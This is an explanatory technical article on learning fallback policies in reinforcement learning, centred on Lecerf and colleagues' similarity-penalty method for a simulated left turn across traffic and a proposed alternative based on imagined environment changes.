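# Fallback policies in reinforcement learning derived from imagined changes to the environment

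## What is a fallback policy, and what can change in an environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns a task from rewards and penalties. Training usually produces a single policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. This main policy is optimal in the environment where the agent trained. A fallback policy is a second policy that a designer prepares in advance for use when the main policy is likely to fail. Some papers call it a contingency policy.

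Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained a simulated car to turn left across oncoming traffic. The agent controls only the car's acceleration, in six settings from −4 to 2 m/s², and all the cars start at 20 m/s. It loses 5 points for a collision and 0.1 for every other time step, so a quick crossing scores best. The car can either accelerate and pass ahead of the first oncoming car, or slow down and pass between two oncoming cars. The main policy accelerates. The researchers then imitated a loss of sensor accuracy by enlarging the first oncoming car's collision radius by half. After this change, the fast crossing ended in a collision, but the slow crossing was still safe.

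Another driver can have the same effect. Lecerf's doctoral thesis, *Robust Learning for Autonomous Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2022), describes a version of the junction where some oncoming drivers slow down for a car near the crossing point and others ignore it. A gap that is wide enough in front of a considerate driver may be too small in front of an aggressive one.

### States, policies and values

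Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. At the junction, a state contains the car's position and speed, plus the position and time-to-collision of each of the three nearest other cars. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

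A real car has access only to sensor readings. A partially observable MDP models this by adding an observation function $O(o\mid s)$, the probability of reading $o$ when the true state is $s$. To act well, the agent then needs to remember past readings or maintain a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

With full observation, a policy $\pi$ maps states to actions. Its value in state $s$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there:

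$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_t=\pi(s_t)\right]$$

A run with a reward of 1 on its third step and 3 on its fifth has a discounted return of $0.8^2\cdot 1+0.8^4\cdot 3\approx 1.87$ when $\gamma=0.8$. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ achieves $V^*(s)=\max_\pi V^\pi(s)$. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every finite discounted MDP has at least one deterministic policy that achieves this maximum in all states. A single policy can therefore be the best way to do the task from any state, as long as the MDP does not change.

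### What can change

The definitions above assume a fixed environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists factors that break this assumption in practice, including weather, network traffic and user behaviour. The environment parameters $\mu$ are the numbers that determine how the environment behaves and what the agent observes, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under those parameters. An imagined environment $\mu'$ is a hypothesised modification of the training environment. The uncertainty set is the set of environments the designer treats as possible.

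| What changes | Symbol | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | $P$ | Wet tarmac lengthens the braking distance |
| Observations | $O$ | Fog blurs the measured positions of oncoming cars |
| Available actions | $A$ | A brake fault removes the −4 m/s² setting |
| Reward | $R$ | A new traffic rule penalises stopping inside the junction |
| Other agents | usually $P$ | A driver who used to give way no longer does |

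A formal description of the environment rarely needs a separate symbol for other agents. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the density, speed and aggressiveness of surrounding traffic as changes to the transition probabilities and the safety cost, while keeping the states the same. The designer could instead make the other driver's temperament a hidden part of the state and train with both aggressive and non-aggressive drivers. An aggressive driver would then be a case for the main policy to handle rather than a change to the environment.

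The sensor test at the junction enlarged the radius that determines which positions count as a collision, but left the readings as accurate as before. Under the table's categories, it was therefore not really a change in observations. The larger radius reasonably represents the need for a wider safety margin, but the test doesn't show how either crossing would perform with blurred readings.

Researchers have studied some of these changes more than others. The 2020 review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes work on changing action spaces and observation functions as less common, and reports no known method that lets every element vary. Lecerf is interested in cases where the goal, and therefore most of the reward, stays the same while the surroundings change.

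### Why the best policy can become a bad one

In a sense, every policy is a contingency plan. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012) describes an optimal policy as a plan with a branch for each situation the agent might encounter. If an oncoming car has a one-in-ten chance of braking in the model, the main policy includes an action for the case where it brakes. But the main policy is optimal for the probabilities in $\mu$. If those probabilities change, its actions may be wrong even in states the agent visited thousands of times in training.

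Changing a single number can change the best choice. In a small example of Lecerf's, the agent picks between an early reward and a later, larger one. At $\gamma=0.8$ the later reward is worth more, 2.05 against 1.6, but at $\gamma=0.7$ the early one is worth more, 1.4 against 1.2. The designer sets the discount factor $\gamma$, which is not a property of the road, but a change in transition probabilities can reverse the choice in the same way.

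Optimisation also tends to reduce safety margins. Under the junction's rewards, a crossing that narrowly avoids a collision scores as well as an equally quick one with ten metres to spare, and the penalty of 0.1 per step favours quicker crossings, even if they leave less room. Training can also discard the alternatives. In Lecerf's experiments, the agent learned a conservative crossing early on and later replaced it with a more aggressive one, an effect that Lecerf calls policy forgetfulness.

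How hard a change hits a policy depends on where the policy takes the agent. The state-visit distribution records this as the discounted share of time spent in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t=s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a two-state example about maintaining a machine that starts in good condition. Under the optimal policy, the shares are 0.6897 for the good state and 0.3103 for the other. Without discounting, they would be 0.6667 and 0.3333, because discounting gives more weight to the starting state.

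The connection with value is direct. Averaged over starting states, $V^\pi=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$, where $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and that one policy moves at once from the start into a left lane and stays there, while another does the same on the right. Each has a share of 0.1 at the start and 0.9 in its own lane. A change that costs one point per step in the left lane lowers the value of the left-lane policy by $0.9/0.1=9$ and leaves the right-lane policy untouched. (If the change affects the transitions, $d^\pi$ shifts too, and the sum has to use the new shares.)

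Lecerf and colleagues assume that problems are local, so a fallback policy that visits different states has a good chance of escaping them. That assumption fits uncertainty about one oncoming car, but not worn brakes, which lengthen every stop on every route.

### Measuring the loss

The regret of a policy in a given environment is the value of the best policy for that environment minus the value of the policy used:

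$$\mathrm{reg}(\mu,\pi)=V^*_\mu-V^\pi_\mu$$

Suppose the fast crossing at the junction takes 20 steps, the slow one takes 30, and these are the only two candidate policies (the step counts are invented). With the junction's rewards undiscounted, the fast policy has a value of −2 in the training environment and the slow one has −3, so their regrets are 0 and 1. After the change, the fast policy crashes on its tenth step and gets −5.9, while the slow policy still gets −3. The fast policy's regret is now 2.9 and the slow policy's is 0.

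Why not simply compare values? Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a low value has two possible explanations: the policy may be bad, or the environment may be hard for every policy. Regret separates them. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning "regret" often means the reward an agent forgoes while it is still learning, which is a different quantity.)

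In the invented example, a designer who keeps both policies can have zero regret in both environments if the right policy is used in each. Engelen and colleagues state that their regret for a set of policies also assumes the best policy is used, and ignores what it takes to find out which one that is.

### Four responses to change

A designer who expects the environment to change can train one cautious policy and use it everywhere. Formally, this is a robust policy, chosen to maximise its worst-case value over the uncertainty set. The agent doesn't have to diagnose changes or switch policies. However, the hardest environments in the set determine how it behaves, even when they are improbable or a few observations would rule them out.

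Another possibility is a single policy that adapts as it acts. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys agents that keep their parameters fixed after training and adjust their actions to the history they have observed. Such an agent can cope with changes that nobody listed, but it needs time to gather evidence, and a car at 20 m/s covers 40 metres in two seconds. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint* addresses this delay with a method that predicts how much adaptation a change will demand, checks whether the learner can manage it in time, and restricts the available actions when it cannot. A single policy that generalises over many MDPs also needs far more training samples, in Lecerf's judgement.

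Replanning means computing a new plan when the old one fails, so the agent spends no effort on contingencies that never arise. But the agent needs a model of the new situation and time to search it. A model-free agent can't replan this way because it learned its policy without building a model of the environment.

The remaining response is to prepare a small set of policies in advance, called a policy portfolio, and choose among them. The smallest interesting portfolio is a main policy with one fallback. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the true environment becomes known shortly before the agent starts, so the choice can be made then. Engelen and colleagues instead choose during operation, as observations accumulate.

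### When preparation pays

*Contingency Planning for Planetary Rovers*, by Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives three reasons why Mars rovers should prepare for problems in advance rather than rely on replanning alone. First, a rover has very little computing power. Second, many of its actions are risky enough to need approval from the ground, and commands are typically sent only once a day. Third, some remedies need advance preparation. For example, a backup system may have to warm up before anyone can switch to it, however fast the planner is. The paper also cites an estimate that the Mars Pathfinder rover spent much of its life idle, either because a plan had failed or because its commands were so conservative.

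Policies can need approval even when computing power is plentiful. Lutz and colleagues mention treatment protocols that may each require clinical validation, and rescue teams that have to train for a strategy before they can use it. A fixed fallback can go through the same tests as the main policy, whereas a policy that keeps changing is hard to validate.

The consequences of failure matter as much as the time available. In *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), Pryor and Collins give the example of someone who trusts a sunny forecast, leaves the umbrella at home, and cannot use it once the rain starts. They also concede that ignoring contingencies may be more efficient when there is little uncertainty or recovery is easy.

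### From contingency plans to learned fallbacks

Classical AI planners did not need fallback plans because they assumed full knowledge of the starting conditions and of the effects of every action. Warren in 1976 and Peot and Smith in 1992 worked on plans with branches before Pryor and Collins described their planner, Cassandra. Its plans include explicit decision steps, where the agent picks a branch, and the actions needed to gather the information for that decision. But someone had to list every source of uncertainty and every possible outcome beforehand, and Cassandra planned for all the outcomes that affected the goal. It was also too slow for practical use.

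Dearden and colleagues were more selective, starting from a single plan and adding branches one at a time where a branch would gain the most. This is not always where the plan is most likely to fail. Suppose a rover has 20 units of power and must perform two actions, each of which uses between 5 and 15. It is most likely to fail at the second action, but by then it has no power left to run an alternative that needs it. The hand-off state, in which control passes from one policy to another, therefore has to come while the fallback can still work.

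Learning removed the need to write the alternatives by hand. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes damaged robots that recovered in under two minutes by trial and error, guided by a precomputed map of thousands of behaviours and their predicted performance. Although that is quick for a robot with a broken leg, a car in a junction can't wait two minutes, so it needs its alternative ready to run.

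Lecerf's thesis credits Pryor and Collins for the idea of contingency planning. It describes people forming a plan B by imagining a variation of the environment in which their usual approach no longer works, then looking for the best solution to that case. At the junction, Lecerf and colleagues instead trained the second policy in the original environment and penalised it for resembling the first.

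## Can a fallback be found by penalising similarity to the main policy?

In this method, two agents learn the same task in the same environment, and one loses reward for behaving like the other. The designer doesn't have to specify what might go wrong later. Because both agents are model-free, the designer also doesn't need a description of how the environment works, only the ability to run it many times.

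### The two conditions

A fallback policy should do the task reasonably well, and it should do it differently from the main policy. Lecerf and colleagues turn these requirements into two inequalities. The value condition lets the fallback $\pi_1$ fall short of the main policy $\pi^*$ by less than a margin $\varepsilon$, measured from the starting state $s_0$:

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V^{\pi_1}(s_0)<\varepsilon$$

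A designer who knows the lowest acceptable score $G_{\min}$ can set $\varepsilon=V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-G_{\min}$. When a task instead has a clear goal, such as crossing the junction without a collision, Lecerf counts any policy that reaches the goal as valid, even a slow one.

The distance condition requires the behavioural distance $M$ to be at least the distance threshold $d$:

$$M(\pi_1,\pi^*)\ge d$$

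To compute $M$, the designer picks a feature of the state and compares how the two policies spread their time over its values. In the driving experiment the feature is the car's own speed $v$. If $p_1$ and $p_*$ are the densities of the speeds under the two policies, then

$$M=\int \left|p_1(v)-p_*(v)\right|\,dv$$

The distance $M$ is 0 if the policies spend the same share of time at every speed, and 2 if they have no speed in common. The two distributions overlap by $1-M/2$, so a distance of 1 means that half of the driving is at matching speeds. Speed is a reasonable choice here because the route through the junction is fixed and the agent controls only acceleration, though other features and distance measures are possible. Lecerf and colleagues concede that $d$ is subjective. Two experts could disagree about where one strategy ends and another begins.

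### The penalty

The fallback agent earns the ordinary rewards of the task. At the end of each episode (one complete run) it also receives a penalty:

$$R^{\mathrm{pen}}=-\frac{\alpha}{M+\delta}$$

$\alpha$ sets the weight of the similarity penalty relative to the ordinary rewards. $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, prevents division by zero and caps the penalty at $\alpha/\delta$. In the experiment, $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, so an exact copy of the main policy's speeds would incur a penalty of 10 points, twice that for a collision. The penalty is 1.11 points at $M=0.8$ and 0.67 at $M=1.4$, and a policy with no speed in common with the main one still incurs a penalty of 0.48. Because the penalty falls steeply for near copies and only slowly for policies that already differ, the agent has a strong reason to move away from the main policy but much less reason to move further.

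The penalty is applied at the end of the episode. A penalty at every step would give the agent more frequent feedback, but Lecerf rejected it because it would add up over long trajectories and so count against the slow crossing, which is the longer one. Lecerf also considered spreading the final penalty back over earlier steps, but found that this made no noticeable difference to the speed of learning.

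A drawback of the late penalty is that it depends on all the speeds in the episode, while the agent's input describes only the present moment. The car can reach the same position and speed after quite different driving, so the agent can't tell which penalty it will receive and can only learn the average penalty.

### The training loop

Each agent uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of every available action in the current state. The agents take turns:

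1. The main agent plays an episode and stores each step in its replay buffer, a memory of past experience from which it learns.
2. The fallback agent plays an episode in the same environment.
3. The program compares the speeds in the fallback agent's episode with the average over the last 100 samples in the main agent's buffer, and computes the penalty.
4. It adds the penalty to the reward of the episode's last step and stores the episode in the fallback agent's own buffer.

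The main agent never receives a penalty, so a badly chosen $\alpha$ can spoil the fallback but leaves the main policy alone.

Training both agents at once means that the fallback agent is penalised for resembling a policy that is still changing, so the same fallback episode can earn a different penalty from one round to the next. Averaging over 100 samples smooths this out somewhat, and the fallback agent doesn't start until the main agent's buffer is full. A designer could instead finish training the main policy first, then train the fallback to differ from that fixed policy. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning* (Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi, 2022) is a follow-up that adds a planner to choose between the two policies. It reports that other schedules were not investigated.

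### More than one fallback

The loop extends to $N$ fallbacks. Each one is penalised for similarity to the main policy and to every earlier fallback, and these penalties are added together. This takes $N(N+1)/2$ comparisons per round, or six for three fallbacks. Lecerf and colleagues expect the amount of computation to stay manageable because $N$ only has to match the number of changes the designer anticipates.

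*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of producing a set of different policies. The first optimises all the policies jointly, with a distance constraint on every pair, which states the problem exactly but is hard to solve. The second trains the policies one at a time and keeps each new policy away from only the earlier ones. This can lose value, because an early policy that lies between two good strategies may rule out both.

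Fu and colleagues proved that halving the threshold removes this loss. For any set of policies that are all at least $d$ apart, sequential training with a threshold of $d/2$ finds equally many policies with at least the same total value, provided that $M$ is a true distance and each step finds the best policy allowed. This works because each chosen policy can lie within $d/2$ of at most one member of the original set, since two such members would be less than $d$ apart. After $k$ choices, at least one of the $k+1$ best members is therefore still available.

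Lecerf and colleagues' loop runs in parallel but has the same one-way structure as sequential training. The theorem doesn't carry over directly because it relies on a hard threshold. Under a penalty, an agent will still use the original strategy if it scores well enough to outweigh the penalty.

### A sign error in the adjusted value condition

The penalty lowers the fallback agent's estimate of its own value. To compensate, Lecerf and colleagues replace the value condition with

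$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V^{\pi_1}(s_0)<\varepsilon+\sum R^{\mathrm{pen}}$$

where the sum runs over the policies that the fallback has to avoid. The plus sign is wrong. Every penalty is negative, so adding the sum makes the condition stricter, when the purpose was to make allowance for the penalty.

To see this, let $U$ be the fallback's value from ordinary rewards alone, and let $P\le 0$ be its expected total penalty. In the follow-up paper, Lecerf and colleagues define the fallback's value as ordinary reward plus penalty, so $V^{\pi_1}=U+P$. The original requirement was $V^{\pi^*}-U<\varepsilon$. Substituting $U=V^{\pi_1}-P$ gives

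$$V^{\pi^*}(s_0)-V^{\pi_1}(s_0)<\varepsilon-P$$

The sum should therefore have a minus sign. (If $V^{\pi_1}$ left out the penalty, the original condition would need no adjustment at all.)

Suppose the main policy has a value of −2 and the fallback −3 in ordinary rewards, with $\varepsilon=2$ and a penalty of −0.625. The fallback loses only one point, which is within $\varepsilon$, so it should pass. Its penalised value is −3.625, which is 1.625 below the main policy's value. It therefore passes under the corrected limit of 2.625 but fails under the printed limit of 1.375.

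Lecerf's thesis repeats the same sign error. The error doesn't affect the experiment, because the training loop never checks the condition. Neither $\varepsilon$ nor $d$ appears in the algorithm. The designer sets $\alpha$ and $\delta$, trains the agents, and then has to check whether the result satisfies both conditions.

The value condition can be built into training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, reward a policy for being distinguishable from the others only while its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, which they estimate by first training an ordinary agent. On simulated walking and running robots, they also tried adding this reward to the task reward at all times. The sum made the robots more robust in some tests, including one where a walker's motors failed, but less consistently than the conditional reward. The penalty of Lecerf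 and colleagues is also a plain sum, although it measures difference in another way.

### What happened at the junction

Lecerf and colleagues trained each agent for 300,000 steps, with the six acceleration settings and the rewards described earlier (−5 for a collision and −0.1 for any other step). They used one fallback and set $\alpha=1$ and $\delta=0.1$ after what they call a rough initial sweep.

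The agents behaved alike for about the first 50,000 steps, mostly because both were still exploring at random, and then their behaviour diverged. The main agent reached its best score after about 200,000 steps. The fallback agent improved more slowly at first but reached its best score sooner, because the slow crossing is easier to find by random exploration than the fast one.

That detail suggests a baseline that needs less compute. A designer could save copies of the main agent during training and check whether any of them makes the slow crossing safely. The experiment doesn't include this comparison, so it is hard to say how much the penalty contributes.

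#### Finding a workable α

A simplified calculation shows why the result depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the fast crossing takes 15 steps and the slow one 20, so that they score −1.5 and −2. Let their distances from the main policy be 0.7 and 1.5. (The fast crossing's distance isn't zero because two separately trained agents rarely drive at exactly the same speeds.) With $\delta=0.1$, the penalties are $1.25\alpha$ and $0.625\alpha$. The slow crossing has the better total when $0.625\alpha>0.5$, or $\alpha>0.8$. Below that value, the agent does better by copying the main policy, despite the larger penalty.

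$\alpha$ also has an upper limit. A car that crashes on its tenth step scores −5.9. If its speeds had nothing in common with the main policy's, its penalty would be only $0.476\alpha$, and it would score higher than the slow crossing for $\alpha$ above about 26. These figures are invented, but in general $\alpha$ must be large enough to prevent the fallback from copying the main policy and small enough to keep it useful.

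Lecerf and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 100 and measured the average distance over each fallback agent's last 100 episodes. They found that above a critical value of $\alpha$, the agent switched to a clearly different crossing. Any threshold $d$ between about 0.8 and 1.4 separates the two kinds of behaviour. A lower threshold would accept near copies of the main policy, and a higher one would reject crossings that a person would call different. A threshold of 0.8 allows the two policies to share up to 60% of their speed distribution, and a threshold of 1.4 allows up to 30%.

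This range is for one junction, and the researchers recognised it after the fact because they already knew there were two ways to cross. The reported sweep results include only distances, so they don't show whether the agents with a very large $\alpha$ still crossed safely. In the follow-up, where the other cars' starting positions varied more, the same rough tuning led to $\alpha=3$ instead of 1.

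*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a maze where a single policy can either try for a goal or retreat to a safe square. With a fixed reward of 0.1 for retreating, the policy almost stopped retreating and made many errors. At 0.2, it sometimes reached the goal, but retreating was the most common outcome. At every tested value from 0.3 upwards, it only retreated. One remedy in the paper ties the reward to the policy's current success rate. A designer could try adjusting $\alpha$ in a similar way, for example by raising it until the distance condition holds.

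#### The changed junction

When the first oncoming car's collision radius was enlarged by 50%, the main policy crashed and the fallback did not. Lecerf and colleagues give no crash counts, but present this result as maps of expected return at each speed and time step, averaged over ten sampled trajectories. After the change, the highest returns are in the low-speed region that the fallback already uses.

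The test is fairly easy for the fallback. The main policy cuts in front of the first car, so enlarging that car's radius is the change most likely to make it fail. The fallback passes behind the first car and in front of the second, whose radius stayed the same. Enlarging the second car's radius, or every car's, would have made the fallback more likely to fail too.

The evidence also comes from one simulated junction with one fallback, so the extension to $N$ fallbacks remains a proposal. The researchers chose speed as the feature by hand. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) object to hand-chosen features because designing them takes expertise and they limit the search to kinds of variety that somebody thought of beforehand. Speed could be a misleading feature even at this junction. A car that alternates between hard braking and acceleration would have an unusual speed distribution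 but might still cut in front of the same oncoming car.

### The assumption that changes are local

The penalty contains no information about possible changes to the environment. The case for the method therefore depends on Lecerf's explicit hypothesis that a change affects only part of the state space and that a different path will probably avoid that part.

Kumar and colleagues make the idea precise by defining a set of changed environments in which near-optimal alternatives are enough. An environment belongs to the set if its best policy achieves a return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the training environment and produces the same trajectories in both environments. This means that a decent alternative already exists and the change doesn't affect it. Their example is a forest where one path is blocked but another of similar length is still open.

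The changed junction fits this description, and the method succeeded there, as the theory predicts. Enlarging a collision radius doesn't alter how any car moves, and the slow crossing takes only a few extra steps in the original environment.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one for some environment in their set. An agent would therefore have to learn all of these policies to be sure of covering the whole set. A single fallback covers only the changes under which it still works.

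Worn brakes affect every path, but even a small change can make the fallback fail if it occurs where the paths overlap. Both crossings at the junction follow the same route and differ only in speed and timing, so both cars would drive over a patch of oil in the middle of the turn. The slower car might cope better, but a large difference in speed doesn't guarantee that.

An experiment by Kumar and colleagues shows how alternatives run out as a disturbance grows. They trained five policies for a simulated running robot and then pushed one of its joints for a few time steps. These are the returns at four strengths of push (higher is better):

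| Force | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86.3 | −87.2 | −133.1 | −77.0 | −72.3 |
| 300 | −222.7 | −357.0 | −397.9 | −1238.7 | −424.1 |
| 500 | −868.9 | −528.3 | −283.7 | −1196.3 | −669.5 |
| 900 | −1249.3 | −1238.3 | −1425.1 | −1264.4 | −1282.5 |

Policy 5 performs best without a push, and policy 4 is a close second. Keeping only those two would give poor results at a force of 300, where policy 4 collapses and policy 1 performs best. At 500, the best is policy 3, which is the weakest of the five in the training environment. At 900, none of them performs well. Training scores gave little indication of which alternative would be useful.

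A variety of policies can sometimes help even when a change affects all of them. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis built large collections of different walking policies for a simulated two-legged robot, then changed the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot. Every gait depends on friction, but some depend on it less than others. Their best policy stayed effective over a wide range of friction, with a total score across the range of about 1,430, against 496 for the method of Kumar and colleagues. However, this is the score of whichever policy in the collection did best after the change. There is no particular reason to expect a single fallback, chosen because its behaviour is far from the main policy's, to cope as well.

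Some newer work on vehicles starts from possible failures instead. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes FORTRESS (Ganai and colleagues, 2025), which uses large pretrained models to anticipate how things could go wrong and generates fallback plans for those cases in real time. Lecerf came to a similar view by the end of the thesis, criticising the similarity penalty as a way of learning different strategies "blindly" in the hope that one will suit the changed environment.

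## What changes when the fallback is the best policy for an imagined environment?

Lecerf's alternative, described in about a page of the thesis's closing chapter, bases training on how people form a plan B. The designer first searches for an "environment B", the most likely change to the environment that would call for a different plan, and then computes the best policy for it.

### From a different policy to a different environment

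Both methods use a behavioural distance $M$ and a distance threshold $d$, but search for different things. In the table, $\pi^*_\mu$ is the best policy for the parameters $\mu$, so the main policy is $\pi^*_\mu$ for the training parameters.

| | Similarity penalty | Imagined environment |
|---|---|---|
| Search for | a policy $\pi_1$ | parameters $\mu'$ |
| Distance condition | $M(\pi_1,\pi^*_\mu)\ge d$ | $M(\pi^*_{\mu'},\pi^*_\mu)\ge d$ |
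| Must do well in | the training environment | the imagined environment |
| Keep as fallback | $\pi_1$ | $\pi^*_{\mu'}$ |

Lecerf lets $\mu'$ change the dynamics and the observations but not the reward.

The value condition disappears, so a fallback no longer has to score within $\varepsilon$ of the main policy in the training environment. This is reasonable for a policy that the agent will use only after a change. However, the imagined environment could be so harsh that even the best policy for it is poor. A designer could require $\pi^*_{\mu'}$ to reach the lowest acceptable score $G_{\min}$ in $\mu'$, but Lecerf's formula has no such condition.

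The new method also requires a simulator or model with adjustable parameters, whereas the similarity penalty requires only the training environment. The junction simulator would work. Lecerf and colleagues used the enlarged collision radius only to test a finished fallback, but they could have trained one with it.

"Imagined" has another common meaning in reinforcement learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes DreamerV3, a program that learns a model of its environment from real experience and trains its policy on trajectories generated by that model. The model is supposed to match the real environment, and its errors carry over into the policy. Lecerf's $\mu'$, by contrast, deliberately differs from the training environment, so a model learned from data collected before the change may be poorly suited to simulating it.

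An agent can also imagine the changed environment after the change has happened. In the dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), an agent revises its model of the environment's rules when it detects a discrepancy, then learns from both practice in the revised model and real experience. This agent doesn't have to guess which change will come, but it has to relearn while already acting in the changed environment. Lecerf's agent would have its fallback ready if the designer had imagined the right sort of change.

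### An umbrella or no shirt

Lecerf's example is someone choosing what to wear for a walk. It is sunny now but may rain later, and the main policy is to wear just a shirt. An agent that only has to behave differently from the main policy might learn to take an umbrella, or it might learn to go out without a shirt. Both are different enough, but only the umbrella helps in the rain. An agent that imagines rain and looks for the best way to dress for it finds the umbrella directly. Lecerf expects this approach to eliminate useless policies.

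If the distance condition is the only restriction, the no-shirt policy may satisfy the new condition just as the umbrella does. A heatwave is also a change in the weather, and going without a shirt may well be the best policy for one. To exclude that policy, the walker needs a reason to imagine rain rather than a heatwave.

### The missing probability

Lecerf's text gives that reason by describing environment B as having "the most expected modification to the original environment". But the formula contains only the distance constraint, so any $\mu'$ that changes the best policy enough will satisfy it, no matter how unlikely that $\mu'$ is.

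Combining the text with the formula gives a complete optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\mu'\in\,\mathcal{U}}\; p(\mu')\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(\pi^*_{\mu'},\pi^*_{\mu})\ge d$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $p(\mu')$ is the probability that the designer assigns to each environment in it. This equation is an interpretation of Lecerf's text and does not appear in the thesis, which gives no algorithm or experiment for the proposal. Without the constraint, the answer would often be no change, or one too small to matter.

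The thesis contains most of what this requires. In its last experiments, $\mu$ specifies whether each oncoming driver is aggressive or cooperative. The agent starts every run with a uniform distribution over these settings and discards those that the drivers' speeds contradict. But Lecerf used this distribution only to choose between two finished policies, and trained both with every driver aggressive.

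With three oncoming drivers there are only eight settings, so a designer could train a policy for each one and measure its distance from the main policy. A uniform distribution over the settings wouldn't help the designer choose among those that pass, because they would all be equally likely. But suppose each driver has a 0.9 probability of being aggressive, independently of the others. The most likely changed settings then have exactly one cooperative driver, with a probability of $0.9\cdot0.9\cdot0.1=0.081$ each, and the designer would check those three first.

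Several environments can share the same best policy, so "most expected" could also mean the fallback whose environments have the largest total probability. Suppose one policy is best in a single environment with probability 0.05, and another is best in ten environments with probability 0.02 each. The optimisation problem above selects the first policy, although the second is four times as likely to be the one needed. Lecerf's wording refers to a single modification, which fits the problem as written, but choosing by total probability is arguably closer to what a designer wants.

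### A precedent in telescope scheduling

Preparing for the most likely failure is an older idea. *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (Drummond, Bresina and Swanson, 1994) applied it to an automatic telescope that works through a list of observations each night. Each observation has to start within a set interval, but the time needed to centre each star is unpredictable. Timing errors accumulate, and the schedule breaks if the next observation comes up outside its interval.

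Their algorithm runs during the day. It estimates when each observation could finish, then calculates the probability that the schedule breaks at each point by multiplying the chance of getting that far by the chance of then being outside the interval. If the telescope has a 0.8 chance of reaching an observation and, when it does, a 0.25 chance of reaching it at the wrong time, the probability of a break there is 0.2. The algorithm finds the most likely break, calls an ordinary scheduler to plan the rest of the night from that point, and stores the result as a branch. It can then do the same for the next most likely break.

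Drummond and colleagues tested this in a simulator, using observation requests and timing statistics from a real telescope. The original schedule had 116 observations and a 0.4 probability of breaking at a point 14% of the way through the night. One prepared alternative removed that break but introduced a possible new one at 25%. With ten alternatives, the schedule ran for 96% of the night on average.

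This is close to the optimisation problem above, but without the distance constraint, which is unnecessary because a telescope that has missed the interval cannot continue with the schedule. A reinforcement-learning policy has an action for every state and will carry on in a changed environment, perhaps with bad results, so Lecerf's method needs a distance threshold in place of a clear definition of failure. Drummond and colleagues also had records of how long each observation usually took, which made their probabilities much easier to estimate than those of a rare change on the road.

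### The similarity penalty changes the problem too

The older method also changes the environment. Lecerf describes it as training extra agents "in modified versions of the MDP". Lecerf and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary reward, so the fallback agent is trained to find the best policy for a modified junction, where the cars and physics are the same but driving like the main agent is penalised. Both methods optimise for a changed problem, but rain or a faulty sensor might really occur, whereas nobody expects to meet this penalty on the road.

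The similarity penalty is also an unusual kind of reward because it depends on the whole episode. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, most work assumes that a reward depends on the current state and action, or on the latest transition.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi et al., 2022) shows how to turn an objective of this kind into an ordinary MDP. Each state of the new MDP is the entire history of the episode so far. The agent gets a single reward, at the last step, calculated from the full history. The similarity method also has the usual reward at every step, which fits into the same construction. The drawback is that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If a car can be in any of ten speed bands at each of 15 steps, there are $10^{15}$ possible full histories.

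A related problem is that the usual algorithms rely on Bellman equations, which calculate a state's value from the next reward and the value of the state that follows. Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025) note in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* that the classical equations fail when the objective is a non-linear function of the state distribution. An imagined environment with the original reward avoids this problem. Once the designer has chosen $\mu'$, training the fallback is the same kind of task as training the main policy. Finding $\mu'$ is the hard part and requires its own methods.

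A reward for being different can take the more ordinary form of a reward at every step. In *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022) give each policy such a reward and update it as the policies change. Suppose the main policy drives only in the left lane, while the fallback currently spends 40% of its time there and 60% in the right lane. The simplest version of their formula subtracts the main policy's share of time in each lane from the fallback's. The fallback then earns $0.4-1=-0.6$ for a step in the left lane and $0.6-0=0.6$ for a step in the right lane, which encourages it to spend more time in the right lane.

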